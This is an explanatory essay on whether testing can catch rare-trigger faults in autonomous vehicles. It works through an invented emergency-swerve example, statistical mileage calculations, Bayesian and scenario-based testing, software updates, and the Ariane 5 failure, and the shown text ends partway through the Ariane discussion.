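# Whether software testing can detect rare-trigger failures in autonomous systems

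## What a rare-trigger failure is, and the argument that testing cannot find it

A rare-trigger failure is wrong behaviour by a machine or program that occurs only under a very unusual condition. The defect that causes it can remain in the software for years without doing harm. Such failures matter most in autonomous systems, which sense their surroundings and act without a person controlling each movement, such as self-driving cars, drones, and some aircraft and robots. Developers test these systems heavily before release. The question is whether any practical amount or kind of testing can find a defect whose trigger almost never occurs. A four-premise argument concludes that it cannot.

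The word "bug" is too loose for judging that argument. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying cause, here a defect in the software. When activated, it produces an error, which is a wrong value or state inside the system. If the error spreads far enough to change what the system does for its users, the result is a failure. Many errors never spread that far, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. A fault is dormant while it produces no error, and the input that activates it is its "activation pattern", or trigger. A trigger can be an input from outside, a value the software computes internally, or a combination of circumstances.

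Avizienis and colleagues hold that most of the faults remaining in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that their activation depends on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which seldom occur and are hard to reproduce. This is roughly what one would expect, since ordinary testing removes the faults that often cause failures.

Software also differs from machinery in that it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli stress in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults are present from the first day. Failures look random only because inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. The fault is always there, so how rarely it causes a failure depends on how often the setting produces its trigger. The same software might fail once a decade on motorways and once a month in a crowded city centre. Engineers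 call the frequency of each kind of situation in real use the operational profile, and a failure is always rare relative to some operational profile.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the software in a conventional self-driving car as a pipeline. Perception software uses sensor data to detect and classify objects and estimate their positions and velocities. Prediction software forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning software then chooses a path, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Autoware, an open-source driving system that *Txt2Sce* (2025) uses as its example, also has a localization module, which combines map data and sensor readings to work out where the car is.

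Many designs include an estimate of danger somewhere along this pipeline. *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (Altendorfer and Wilkmann, 2017) shows how a car could estimate the probability of a collision within the next three seconds. The method starts from the other vehicle's estimated position and velocity, and the uncertainty in each. It projects these forward, adding uncertainty over time because the other driver may brake, accelerate or carry on. For each future moment it calculates the rate at which the possible paths cross the boundary of the car, then sums that rate over the three seconds to get an upper bound on the collision probability. In one simulated case, with the other vehicle starting ten metres ahead, the probability passed 60% within six seconds.

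Other estimators also account for the severity of the collision. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as expected severity, R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz, where z is a combination of positions, headings and speeds, p(z) is how probable that combination is, and s(z) is the severity of the resulting crash. The integral covers all combinations that amount to a collision. If every crash counts as equally severe, the formula reduces to the probability of a collision.

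A danger estimate of either sort has no effect until another part of the software acts on it. The estimator is the triggering component, the part whose output sets off the behaviour, and an emergency braking or steering routine is the responding component. A failure can occur even when the triggering component has no fault, because the responding component may handle an accurate warning badly.

Some autonomous driving systems now use an end-to-end design instead of a pipeline of separately developed stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that developers of a pipeline may tune the perception stage for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, or build a prediction stage whose forecasts the planner cannot use. End-to-end systems address this by training the stages together for the final driving behaviour, and some use a single learned model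 that maps sensor inputs directly to driving actions. The pipeline is easier to reason about, so it comes first.

### Where testing happens

Tests take place at four levels. A component test feeds chosen inputs to one part of the software, such as the planner, and checks the output. Simple stand-ins, called stubs, often replace the parts around it. In simulation, the driving software controls a virtual car in computed traffic. Closed-track tests put a real car through staged hazards, and road tests expose it to whatever happens in public traffic. Broadly, each level is more realistic than the one before but gives testers less control over what happens.

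Regulators now expect manufacturers to use most of these methods. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show sound design and validation through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Their virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers must keep monitoring performance after deployment. Road trials usually come last because, as Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) notes, they carry the risks to life that developers are trying to avoid.

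Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, and distinguished tests of single modules from tests of the whole system. The needs they identified from the answers included more diverse corner cases (unusual situations or combinations of conditions) and a smaller gap between simulated and real-world results.

### The swerve example

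Suppose a car has an estimator that calculates, ten times a second, the probability of a collision within the next three seconds. Whenever the estimate exceeds 0.5, an emergency routine takes over and swerves right, without checking the cycle lane on that side. This happens on average once in 10 million miles, and in one in twenty of those cases a cyclist is in the lane.

The car is invented, but its parts resemble real ones. Ten cycles a second is the low end of the usual range for real-time software, according to Butler and Finelli. Emergency steering is also sensible to build. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of emergencies at a T-junction, varying the car's speed, time to impact and road grip. Their steering strategies avoided the collision 81% of the time and cut the average remaining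 impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone.

The invented car's swerve routine goes straight from the trigger to the manoeuvre, without a step that a careful design includes. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that the Dutch research organisation TNO and the carmaker Renault developed. The system first works out how sharply the car can turn and brake at that moment, then generates a set of paths within those limits. It rejects any path that leaves the driveable space or would meet a moving object, then ranks the remaining paths and selects one. A triggering function starts the manoeuvre at the last moment when it can still prevent the collision.

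The fault is the missing check, which is present on every trip. The trigger is an estimate above 0.5. The harmful failure is a swerve into a lane occupied by a cyclist, which happens on average once in 200 million miles. In the other nineteen out of twenty swerves, the lane is empty, and a routine with the check might well have swerved too. The car avoids a crash, so the manoeuvre looks like a success.

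### A rare estimate and a small estimate

People easily confuse two quantities in this example because both are probabilities. One is the estimator's output, a forecast of the next three seconds. The other is how often the estimator gives such a value, which depends on the car and the traffic it meets.

In the swerve example, the value is large and rarely occurs. An estimate of 0.5 means that a collision is as likely as not. A competent planner slows down or moves away long before a collision becomes that likely, so the estimate hardly ever gets that high. At an average of 30 miles an hour, driving 10 million miles takes about 333,000 hours, and in that time the estimator produces some 12 billion estimates. Roughly one episode among those 12 billion estimates sets off the routine.

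If the rule instead made the car swerve at any collision probability above one in a billion, it could be triggered often, because such a low threshold is easy to exceed. Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that uncertainty about other road users typically keeps the risk above zero in near-collisions. For example, if a car passes in the next lane with two metres of clear space, and the estimator's uncertainty about its sideways position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, the cars would touch only if the estimate were wrong by at least four standard deviations in one particular direction. The chance of that is roughly 3 in 100,000, or some 30,000 times the threshold. The rule might therefore fire every time another car went by, and the developers would probably discover the missing lane check almost immediately.

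A very low threshold therefore tends to make a fault easy to find. A trigger's rarity depends on how often the software meets the condition in use, which the threshold alone does not determine.

### Four conditions for detection

A test can expose the fault in the swerve routine only if four conditions are met. The tested system must include the triggering component, switched on and in the version that the developer will release. The trigger must fire. The resulting error must affect the car's behaviour. Finally, a person or an automatic check must detect that the behaviour was wrong.

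This list adapts a model from software engineering. Ammann and Offutt's version, which *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education* (2023) summarises, has four conditions: reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. The test must reach the defective code, running that code must put the program into an incorrect state, the incorrect state must spread to the final state, and the tester must be able to observe the incorrect part of the final state. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) traces the model back to Voas and credits Li and Offutt with adding revealability. They added it because an automated test needs a test oracle, which decides whether the behaviour was right. Presence should be a separate condition for an autonomous system because testers can run large parts of the software with other parts switched off or stubbed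 out.

Since every condition is necessary, the chance of detection is a product:

P(detected) = P(present) × P(fires, if present) × P(reaches behaviour, if fired) × P(noticed, if it reaches behaviour)

When a car running the full release software drives one mile on a public road, the fault is certain to be present, so the first factor is 1. The trigger has about a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring in that mile, and when it does, the missing check sends the car at a cyclist in 1 case out of 20. That gives 1 in 200 million, before multiplying by the chance that anyone identifies the cause. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a billion miles of driving in a car with no working estimator will not expose the fault through this route.

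The factor for whether a fault reaches behaviour is easy to overlook. The 2019 paper cites work by Lin and colleagues on mutants, which are copies of a program that researchers deliberately alter to see if the tests catch the change. Lin and colleagues concluded that tests miss a mutant mainly because the incorrect state never spreads to the output. A swerve into an empty cycle lane is similar. The defective routine has run in full, but a tester who watches only the car's path sees nothing wrong. A tester who also required a record of the lane check before each swerve would catch the fault even with no cyclist nearby.

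### The argument in four premises

The case against testing runs as follows.

1. A test reveals a fault only if the fault's trigger occurs during the test.
2. A rare trigger will not occur by chance in any feasible test.
3. Testers cannot produce on purpose a trigger they do not know about.
4. Nothing short of running the trigger would reveal the fault.

A trigger can occur in a test either by chance or because a tester arranged it. Premises 2 and 3 rule out both, so by premise 1 the tests don't find the failure. Premise 4 extends the conclusion from testing to everything else a developer might do before release, such as reading the code. In the swerve example, the test fleet drives a few million miles and the estimate never passes 0.5. Nobody stages an emergency beside an occupied cycle lane, because nobody knows of a reason to, so the car goes on sale with the fault. The argument is valid,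 so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. A different kind of evidence bears on each premise.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, and the relevant evidence is the record of what ran during a test. Coverage tools keep such records, usually as a list of the lines of code that the tests executed. How much the premise claims also depends on what it means for a trigger to "occur". If a tester at a workbench types 0.7 into the routine's input, the routine receives the value that activates the fault, though no car is near a collision. The trigger has then occurred, unless "occur" requires a real emergency, in which case the premise makes a much bolder claim.

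The claim that testing will not meet the trigger by chance depends on how often the trigger arises per mile and how many miles a developer can drive or simulate. Butler and Finelli made the classic argument of this kind about life-critical software, whose required failure rates are so low that demonstrating them by testing would take impossibly long. The number of different triggers matters too. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman expects driving to have a "heavy tail", with an enormous number of different rare events that are each unlikely but together carry too much risk to ignore. If so, a test fleet would keep meeting rare events but still miss most of the ones that matter.

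Experiments can show which failures testers can produce without knowing the trigger in advance. Some evidence comes from fault injection, in which testers deliberately feed a component wrong or extreme values and watch how the system responds. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes tests that combine valid and invalid values at the interfaces between parts of a robot's software, without targeting a particular defect. Other evidence comes from automated searches through simulated traffic, and from cases where the trigger is a combination that nobody would think to list. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car must stay stopped until the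 worker turns the sign round. Pedestrians, poles and stop signs are all ordinary, and any decent set of training data contains each of them.

Premise 4 is a claim about methods that never run the trigger, namely code review, tools that analyse a program without executing it, and mathematical proof. Stanford HAI contrasts "black-box" validation, which runs the system in simulation and looks for crashes, with "white-box" methods, which work from the system's internals and ideally prove that no failure is possible. A reviewer can see from the code that the swerve routine never checks the cycle lane, without needing an emergency or a cyclist to reveal it. How far that helps depends on whether reviewers and tools can do the same in software of realistic size, and on whether a learned driving system contains any code for such a routine that they could read.

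## How much testing it takes to meet a rare trigger by chance

Premise 2 is that a rare trigger will not occur by chance in any feasible test. We can largely settle whether this is true of a given fault by arithmetic. In the swerve example, a developer who drives tens of millions of miles will probably meet the trigger, so the premise is false. If the developer would notice the fault only when it injured a cyclist, detecting it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and the premise is close to true.

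### The chance of at least one trigger

Suppose every mile has the same small probability p of producing the trigger, and nothing that happens in one mile affects the next. The chance that a single mile passes without the trigger is 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the chance that n miles all pass without it is (1 − p)^n. What remains is the chance of meeting the trigger at least once:

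P(at least one trigger in n miles) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The approximation on the right is very accurate when p is small and n is large. It depends only on the product np, the expected number of triggers in the test. Butler and Finelli derive the same two formulas for software that runs in a fixed cycle, with p as the probability of failure per input.

In the swerve example, p is 1 in 10 million for the trigger and 1 in 200 million for a swerve into an occupied lane.

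| Test miles | Chance that the estimate passes 0.5 | Chance that the car swerves at a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 63% | 4.9% |
| 30 million | 95% | 14% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 600 million | practically certain | 95% |

When a trigger occurs on average once every ten million miles, a test of that length has a 37% chance of missing it, because some stretches contain two or three triggers and others none. A fleet that drives 3 million miles has about a one in four chance of encountering the trigger.

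In the 95% rows, a tester needs about 3/p miles, because the chance of a miss, e^(−np), falls to 5% when np is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after n miles with no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a run of n miles without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions for industrial software, where a claim of less than one failure per million hours needs 3 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 4.6 million for 99%.

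The miles required differ by a factor of twenty between the table's middle and right-hand columns. The middle column applies if the test oracle includes lane checks, and the right-hand column applies if it covers only collisions.

### Ten billion hours

The pessimism about testing comes largely from aviation, where the required failure rates are far lower. According to Butler and Finelli, life-critical systems have traditionally had to show a failure probability between 10^−7 and 10^−9 for missions of one to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at a rate of 10^−9 per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

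Butler and Finelli consider a system with a 10^−9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers traditionally check such a figure with a life test, running several copies under realistic conditions and waiting for failures. The expected wait for the first failure is the average time between failures divided by the number of copies.

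| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

The result is sound but does not apply to every rare trigger. At 30 miles an hour, the swerve trigger arises about once in 333,000 hours, and the car swerves at a cyclist about once in 6.7 million hours. Both rates fall in the range Butler and Finelli call "moderate reliability". The failure in their worked case is about 1,500 times rarer than the swerve at a cyclist. Cars are also cheap enough for a developer to run hundreds of copies.

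Some software avoids this problem because testers can give it separate demands in bulk. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, notes that 4.61 million successful tests support a claim of one failure in a million demands with 99% confidence, and that a small program can run that many on ordinary computers without much difficulty. By the same reasoning, real-time software requires 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore describes as "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

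### Why debugging does not shorten the wait

Developers repair the faults they find, so the failure rate should fall as testing goes on. Reliability growth models are meant to predict a very low failure rate, without waiting to observe one, by fitting a curve to this decline and extrapolating it.

Butler and Finelli applied this method to data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. One program still failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed, and on less than 0.08% after its sixth was removed. On a logarithmic scale, the decline was close to a straight line. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour requirement is about 2.8 × 10^−15 failures per input, a rate the extended line reaches after 23 bugs are removed. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs, or 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, the last bug alone would take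 between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Even with a slower program that takes one input a minute, tested at 1,000 times normal speed, the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years to appear.

These figures assume that the straight line continues perfectly into a region nobody has observed, which favors the model. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains why the obstacle isn't limited to any one curve. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and each repair improves the program less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

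Littlewood also reproduces Adams's figures for large IBM systems. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of running, and about 28% more would each appear once in about 1,600 years. One such fault hardly matters, but a program with 5,000 of the rarest kind would fail about once a year, and each repair would prevent only one five-thousandth of those failures. This is the heavy tail that Koopman expects in driving, and premise 2 looks strongest in this setting.

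### What a clean record supports

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the other side, asking what an observer may conclude after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it in the light of the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the rate, the answer is simple:

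P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 1 in 11 chance of another 10,000. An observer can be 95% sure of only about the next 53 hours, one-nineteenth of the time already tested.

A stronger prior belief improves the forecast, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that needs an even chance of surviving a million hours, when the testers can run it for only a thousand. An observer who reaches that conclusion after the test must essentially have held it beforehand. They examined three possible sources of evidence for such a belief (the developer's record on earlier products, proofs and the quality of the design) and judged that none could justify the levels of reliability that aviation demands.

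Regulatory guidance for the British nuclear industry limited the reliability anyone could claim for safety-critical software to no better than one failure in 10,000 demands. Guidance for civil aviation set no numerical target for software errors, on the ground that no available method could check one, and prescribed good development practice instead.

### Miles for cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this kind of calculation to cars. It used the exact form of the rule of three, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of failure-free miles required, C is the required confidence and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. Its benchmarks were American drivers' 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

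| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than the human rate, given a test with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

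The mileage in the second row is much larger than in the first because an estimate that precise requires observing about 96 deaths. The third row assumes that testers also want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Kalra and Paddock imagine a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, or about 22 million miles a year. It would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion, so they conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety".

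That conclusion is about proving a low overall rate, not finding a particular fault. The same 100 cars would have a 95% chance of meeting the swerve trigger within 17 months. A car can also pass the statistical test with the fault still in it. Even if every cyclist hit in the swerve example died, the fault would cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the human rate. The car would have about a one in four chance of driving 275 million miles without hitting anyone in the cycle lane.

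Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which Derek Jones asked why the imaginary fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. Lorenzo Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before mass use, which is a different question from how to judge a car already in mass use. The swerve example supports Strigini. Jones's fleet would cover 625 million miles a year, enough for about 62 emergency swerves, three of them at cyclists. It would reveal the fault quickly, but only by exposing people on the road to it.

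### Counting what the developer already knows

The 275 million miles figure comes from a calculation that uses only the car's mileage, although every developer has other evidence about the car before road testing begins. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines road miles with that earlier evidence through a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can honestly supply. The conservative method needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is no higher than our goal". Of the many prior distributions that fit that statement, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer after the test.

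For a test without deaths, the least favourable case is easy to picture. It puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, ε, and the remaining 10% just above the bound the developer wants to prove, p, where a bad car is hardest to distinguish from a good one. The result then reduces to

odds after the test ≈ odds before the test × e^(n(p − ε))

Zhao and colleagues take p as the human death rate and ε as a rate one hundred times lower. A developer who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than ε (odds of 9 to 1) needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that it is no higher than p (odds of 19 to 1). A developer who starts with only 10% confidence (odds of 1 to 9) needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. No amount of driving supports a bound tighter than ε, because the developer's starting belief gives no reason to think the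 rate is below ε.

The method shows how much of the final confidence comes from the prior belief, which in the favourable case is most of it. The result therefore depends heavily on where that belief came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on safety subsystems simple enough to verify by conventional means, such as a backup that brings the car to a safe stop. In the swerve example, the emergency routine is such a subsystem, and it contains the fault. A developer who trusted it for its simplicity would have a 71% chance of completing the 69 million miles without hitting a cyclist, and would then be more confident than before. Prior knowledge reduces the miles that a statistical claim requires, but it does not make the trigger occur any sooner.

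### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach is to measure near misses, which are far more common than crashes, and extrapolate from them to crashes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews work that does this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest or smallest values in a data set. Researchers choose a measure of danger, commonly the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept the same speed and direction. They fit a curve to the most dangerous values recorded and extend it to the point of impact.

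*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) describes two ways of choosing extreme values from a record. The block maxima method divides the record into blocks, keeps the most extreme value from each and fits a generalized extreme value distribution. The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every value beyond a chosen limit and fits a generalized Pareto distribution. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies the first method to sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars. Each pair of vehicles on conflicting paths counts as one block, and the block's extreme value is the shortest time to collision between them with its sign reversed, so a collision lies at zero. If G is the fitted distribution, the estimated chance of a crash in such an encounter is 1 − G(0), which can be calculated even if the record contains no crashes.

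This can save a great deal of driving if there are enough near misses to fit the curve and a crash is simply a worse near miss. The second condition is often reasonable for physical risks on the road but doubtful for software faults. Littlewood and Strigini observe that digital systems lack the continuity that engineers rely on when they overload a bridge or a beam. Software fails on specific combinations of events, and a slightly milder combination may show no sign of the fault.

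In the swerve example, suppose the test fleet records every peak in the collision estimate. An analyst could use the peaks at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to estimate how often the value will pass 0.5, and so learn that the emergency routine will run about once in 10 million miles. That would be useful and might prompt someone to test the routine. But the near misses would not show what the routine does, including that it swerves without checking the lane, because below 0.5 it does not run and the car drives normally.

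### Choosing situations instead of waiting for them

Testers can also stage dangerous situations, in simulation or on a track, instead of sampling traffic as it comes. This should usually be more efficient for rare triggers. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that staging situations is not always more efficient.

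In the model, a single fault causes failure in a fraction q of the situations that arise in real use, and developers repair it perfectly if a test exposes it. After tests on t situations drawn at random from ordinary driving, the fault survives with probability (1 − q)^t, so the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)^t. In scenario-based testing, testers divide driving into types of situation and run a set number of tests on each. If a test of type i exposes the fault with probability dᵢ, and there are tᵢ such tests, the expected failure probability is q times the product of (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ over all types.

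If a fault is confined to one type of situation, the better method is generally the one that runs more tests of that type. Suppose the budget is a million tests, and scenario-based testing divides it equally among 1,000 types, so each gets 1,000 tests. If the faulty type makes up one in a million situations in real driving, random sampling will test it about once, and scenario-based testing is much better. If the faulty type makes up 5% of driving, random sampling will test it about 50,000 times and is much better. When a fault is spread evenly over every type, scenario-based testing is better only if its tests are more likely than ordinary driving to provoke the failure.

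Testing from a list of situations works better than random sampling when the trigger is rare, but only if the list includes the right situation and the tests within it vary enough to hit the fault. A list that covers emergencies and cyclists separately may still lack an emergency beside an occupied cycle lane. Without random sampling, the share of tests that fail also doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road until someone weights each type of situation by how often it occurs in real use, which is hard to measure for rare types.

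### What the formulas take for granted

The mileage figures assume a constant probability per mile, independence between miles, test conditions that match real use, and software that stays the same. Strigini concedes in the mailing-list exchange that such assumptions are normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case, since a safety claim that fails even when every mile counts in full certainly fails in reality. This makes the calculation a good check on exaggerated safety claims, but less useful for estimating the chance of finding a fault, which can be higher or lower when the assumptions are wrong.

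The trigger rate may not be constant across all roads. Suppose that the swerve trigger arises once per 10 million miles on average, but only on city streets, which make up a tenth of real driving. It then arises once per million city miles. A fleet that tests only in cities needs 3 million miles for a 95% chance of meeting it, instead of the 30 million implied by the average, while a fleet that tests only on motorways will never meet it.

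Independence matters because rare conditions tend to occur in clusters. If triggers come five at a time, as they might during a freak ice storm, the average rate can stay the same while the number of separate occasions falls by a factor of five. A 10-million-mile test then has an 18% chance of including one of those occasions, compared with 63% when the triggers are spread out. Repeating the same commuter route has a similar effect, since the thousandth trip adds far fewer new conditions than the first.

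Ladkin and Littlewood require the mix of inputs in future use to be identical to the mix in the operating record, not just very similar. They explain that some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops doing its normal job. The record will usually not include this mode, because nobody regards maintenance as operation. If the new setting occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there despite a perfect history. They also describe software whose developers assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

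Ladkin and Littlewood add the condition that every failure in the record must have been detected. A fleet log violates this condition if it counts swerves into an empty cycle lane as successful manoeuvres. The log would look failure-free, but the rule of three could not validly be applied to it.

### Why each update weakens the evidence

Autonomous vehicles change constantly, and a test record applies only to the version that was tested. For critical systems, Littlewood advises treating a program as new after every repair and counting only the failure-free running since then. A repair usually helps, but it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and the earlier record gives no upper bound on how much worse. Chambers takes the same view of any change to a line of code or a neural network parameter, and cites a July 2019 outage in which one faulty firewall rule at the internet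 company Cloudflare disrupted websites around the world.

This strictness is sensible for a claim about the safety of the released version, but it excludes miles on earlier versions that could also have exposed a given fault. Suppose a developer drives 10 million miles a year and updates the software every month. If the missing lane check was in the code all year, all 10 million miles count, and the chance of finding it is 63%. If the last update introduced it, only the final 830,000 miles count, and the chance is 8%.

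Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, treat the failure rates before and after a change as two unknowns and let assessors state what they know about the relation between them, for example that the new version is probably no worse. Assessors can then carry over some of the old evidence, to the extent that they can justify the link. The paper also considers treating the rate as roughly constant through many updates, on the grounds that an unchanged safety subsystem catches most of the learned driving software's mistakes. It describes this as only a first approximation, because changing the driving software also changes which mistakes the subsystem has to catch.

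That kind of change could affect the swerve routine. If an update makes the planner brake a little later, the collision estimate might pass 0.5 once in a million miles instead of once in 10 million. The routine would then swerve at cyclists ten times as often, even though nobody had edited it. Data from the miles driven before the update would not show this increase.

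## Whether the component that produces the trigger is in the test

The mileage figures for the swerve example hold only if the test car is running the estimator that will go on sale. This condition is the first factor in the detection formula, presence, which the calculations so far set to 1. If presence is 0, the trigger cannot occur in the test, so no mileage can expose the fault, even if the trigger will occur on every trip after release.

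Including the component that produces the trigger should be the easiest of the four conditions to meet, because the developer decides what goes into the test. Engineers still leave components out, often for reasons that are each sensible on their own.

### Four states of the estimator

During a test, the estimator can be running in the version that the developer will release, replaced by a stub, in the car but switched off, or running in some other version. The table gives the chance that the estimate passes 0.5 and sets off the emergency routine at least once in 30 million miles.

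| State of the estimator | Chance that the routine runs |
|---|---|
| Release version, switched on | 95% |
| Stub that always reports a low risk | 0 |
| In the car but switched off | 0 |
| Earlier version that passes 0.5 a hundred times less often | 3% |

An earlier version might behave like the one in the last row if, for example, it averaged its readings over a longer period, so that brief peaks never reached 0.5. It would then pass the threshold once in a billion miles. The expected number of triggers in 30 million miles would be 0.03, so the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.03), or about 3%. Real test records usually mix versions. If the fleet drove 27 million miles with the earlier estimator and the last 3 million with the release version, the expected number would be 0.027 + 0.3, which gives a 28% chance of at least one trigger, nearly all of it from the last 3 million miles.

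Testing a different version of the component can also make the fault easier to find. A crude early estimator that overreacts might exceed 0.5 once in 100,000 miles, so the emergency routine would run about 300 times in 30 million miles. Testers who required a lane check before each swerve would catch the fault very early. Once the developers had tuned out the false alarms, test driving would expose the same fault a hundred times less often.

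Whether a stub has zero chance of triggering the routine also depends on its output. If testers can set it to report 0.7, the routine will run, and testing the responding component alone relies on this. A stub that replays values recorded in ordinary traffic is no more likely to trigger the routine than that traffic was.

What a test reveals also depends on which component is missing. If the estimator is running but the emergency routine is switched off, the estimate still passes 0.5 about three times in 30 million miles, and a log can record each occasion. The developers learn roughly how often the routine will run, and they can later reconstruct those situations with the routine switched on. Until then, the routine's lack of a lane check stays hidden because the car never swerves. If the estimator is missing instead, the log is empty, and the developers can't distinguish it from the log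 of a car that never came near an emergency.

### Ariane 5 and the simulated guidance unit

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, Lions, Lübeck and colleagues (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system. This unit measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the main on-board computer, which steers the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two such units so one could take over if the other failed, but both ran the same software.

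That software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function in it aligned the unit before launch, then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4 this had allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. On Ariane 5 it served no purpose, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value exceeded the limit.

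Developers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. When the conversion failed, the backup unit shut itself down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not happened.

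Here the inertial unit produced the trigger and the on-board computer responded to it. Before the launch, engineers ran many complete simulated flights in a closed loop, in which the computer's commands altered the simulated flight and the altered flight determined its next inputs. These simulations included much of the real equipment, but software modules replaced the two inertial units and supplied their output. Engineers used the real units only in some open-loop tests, which the inquiry understood to be checks of electrical connections and low-level communication.

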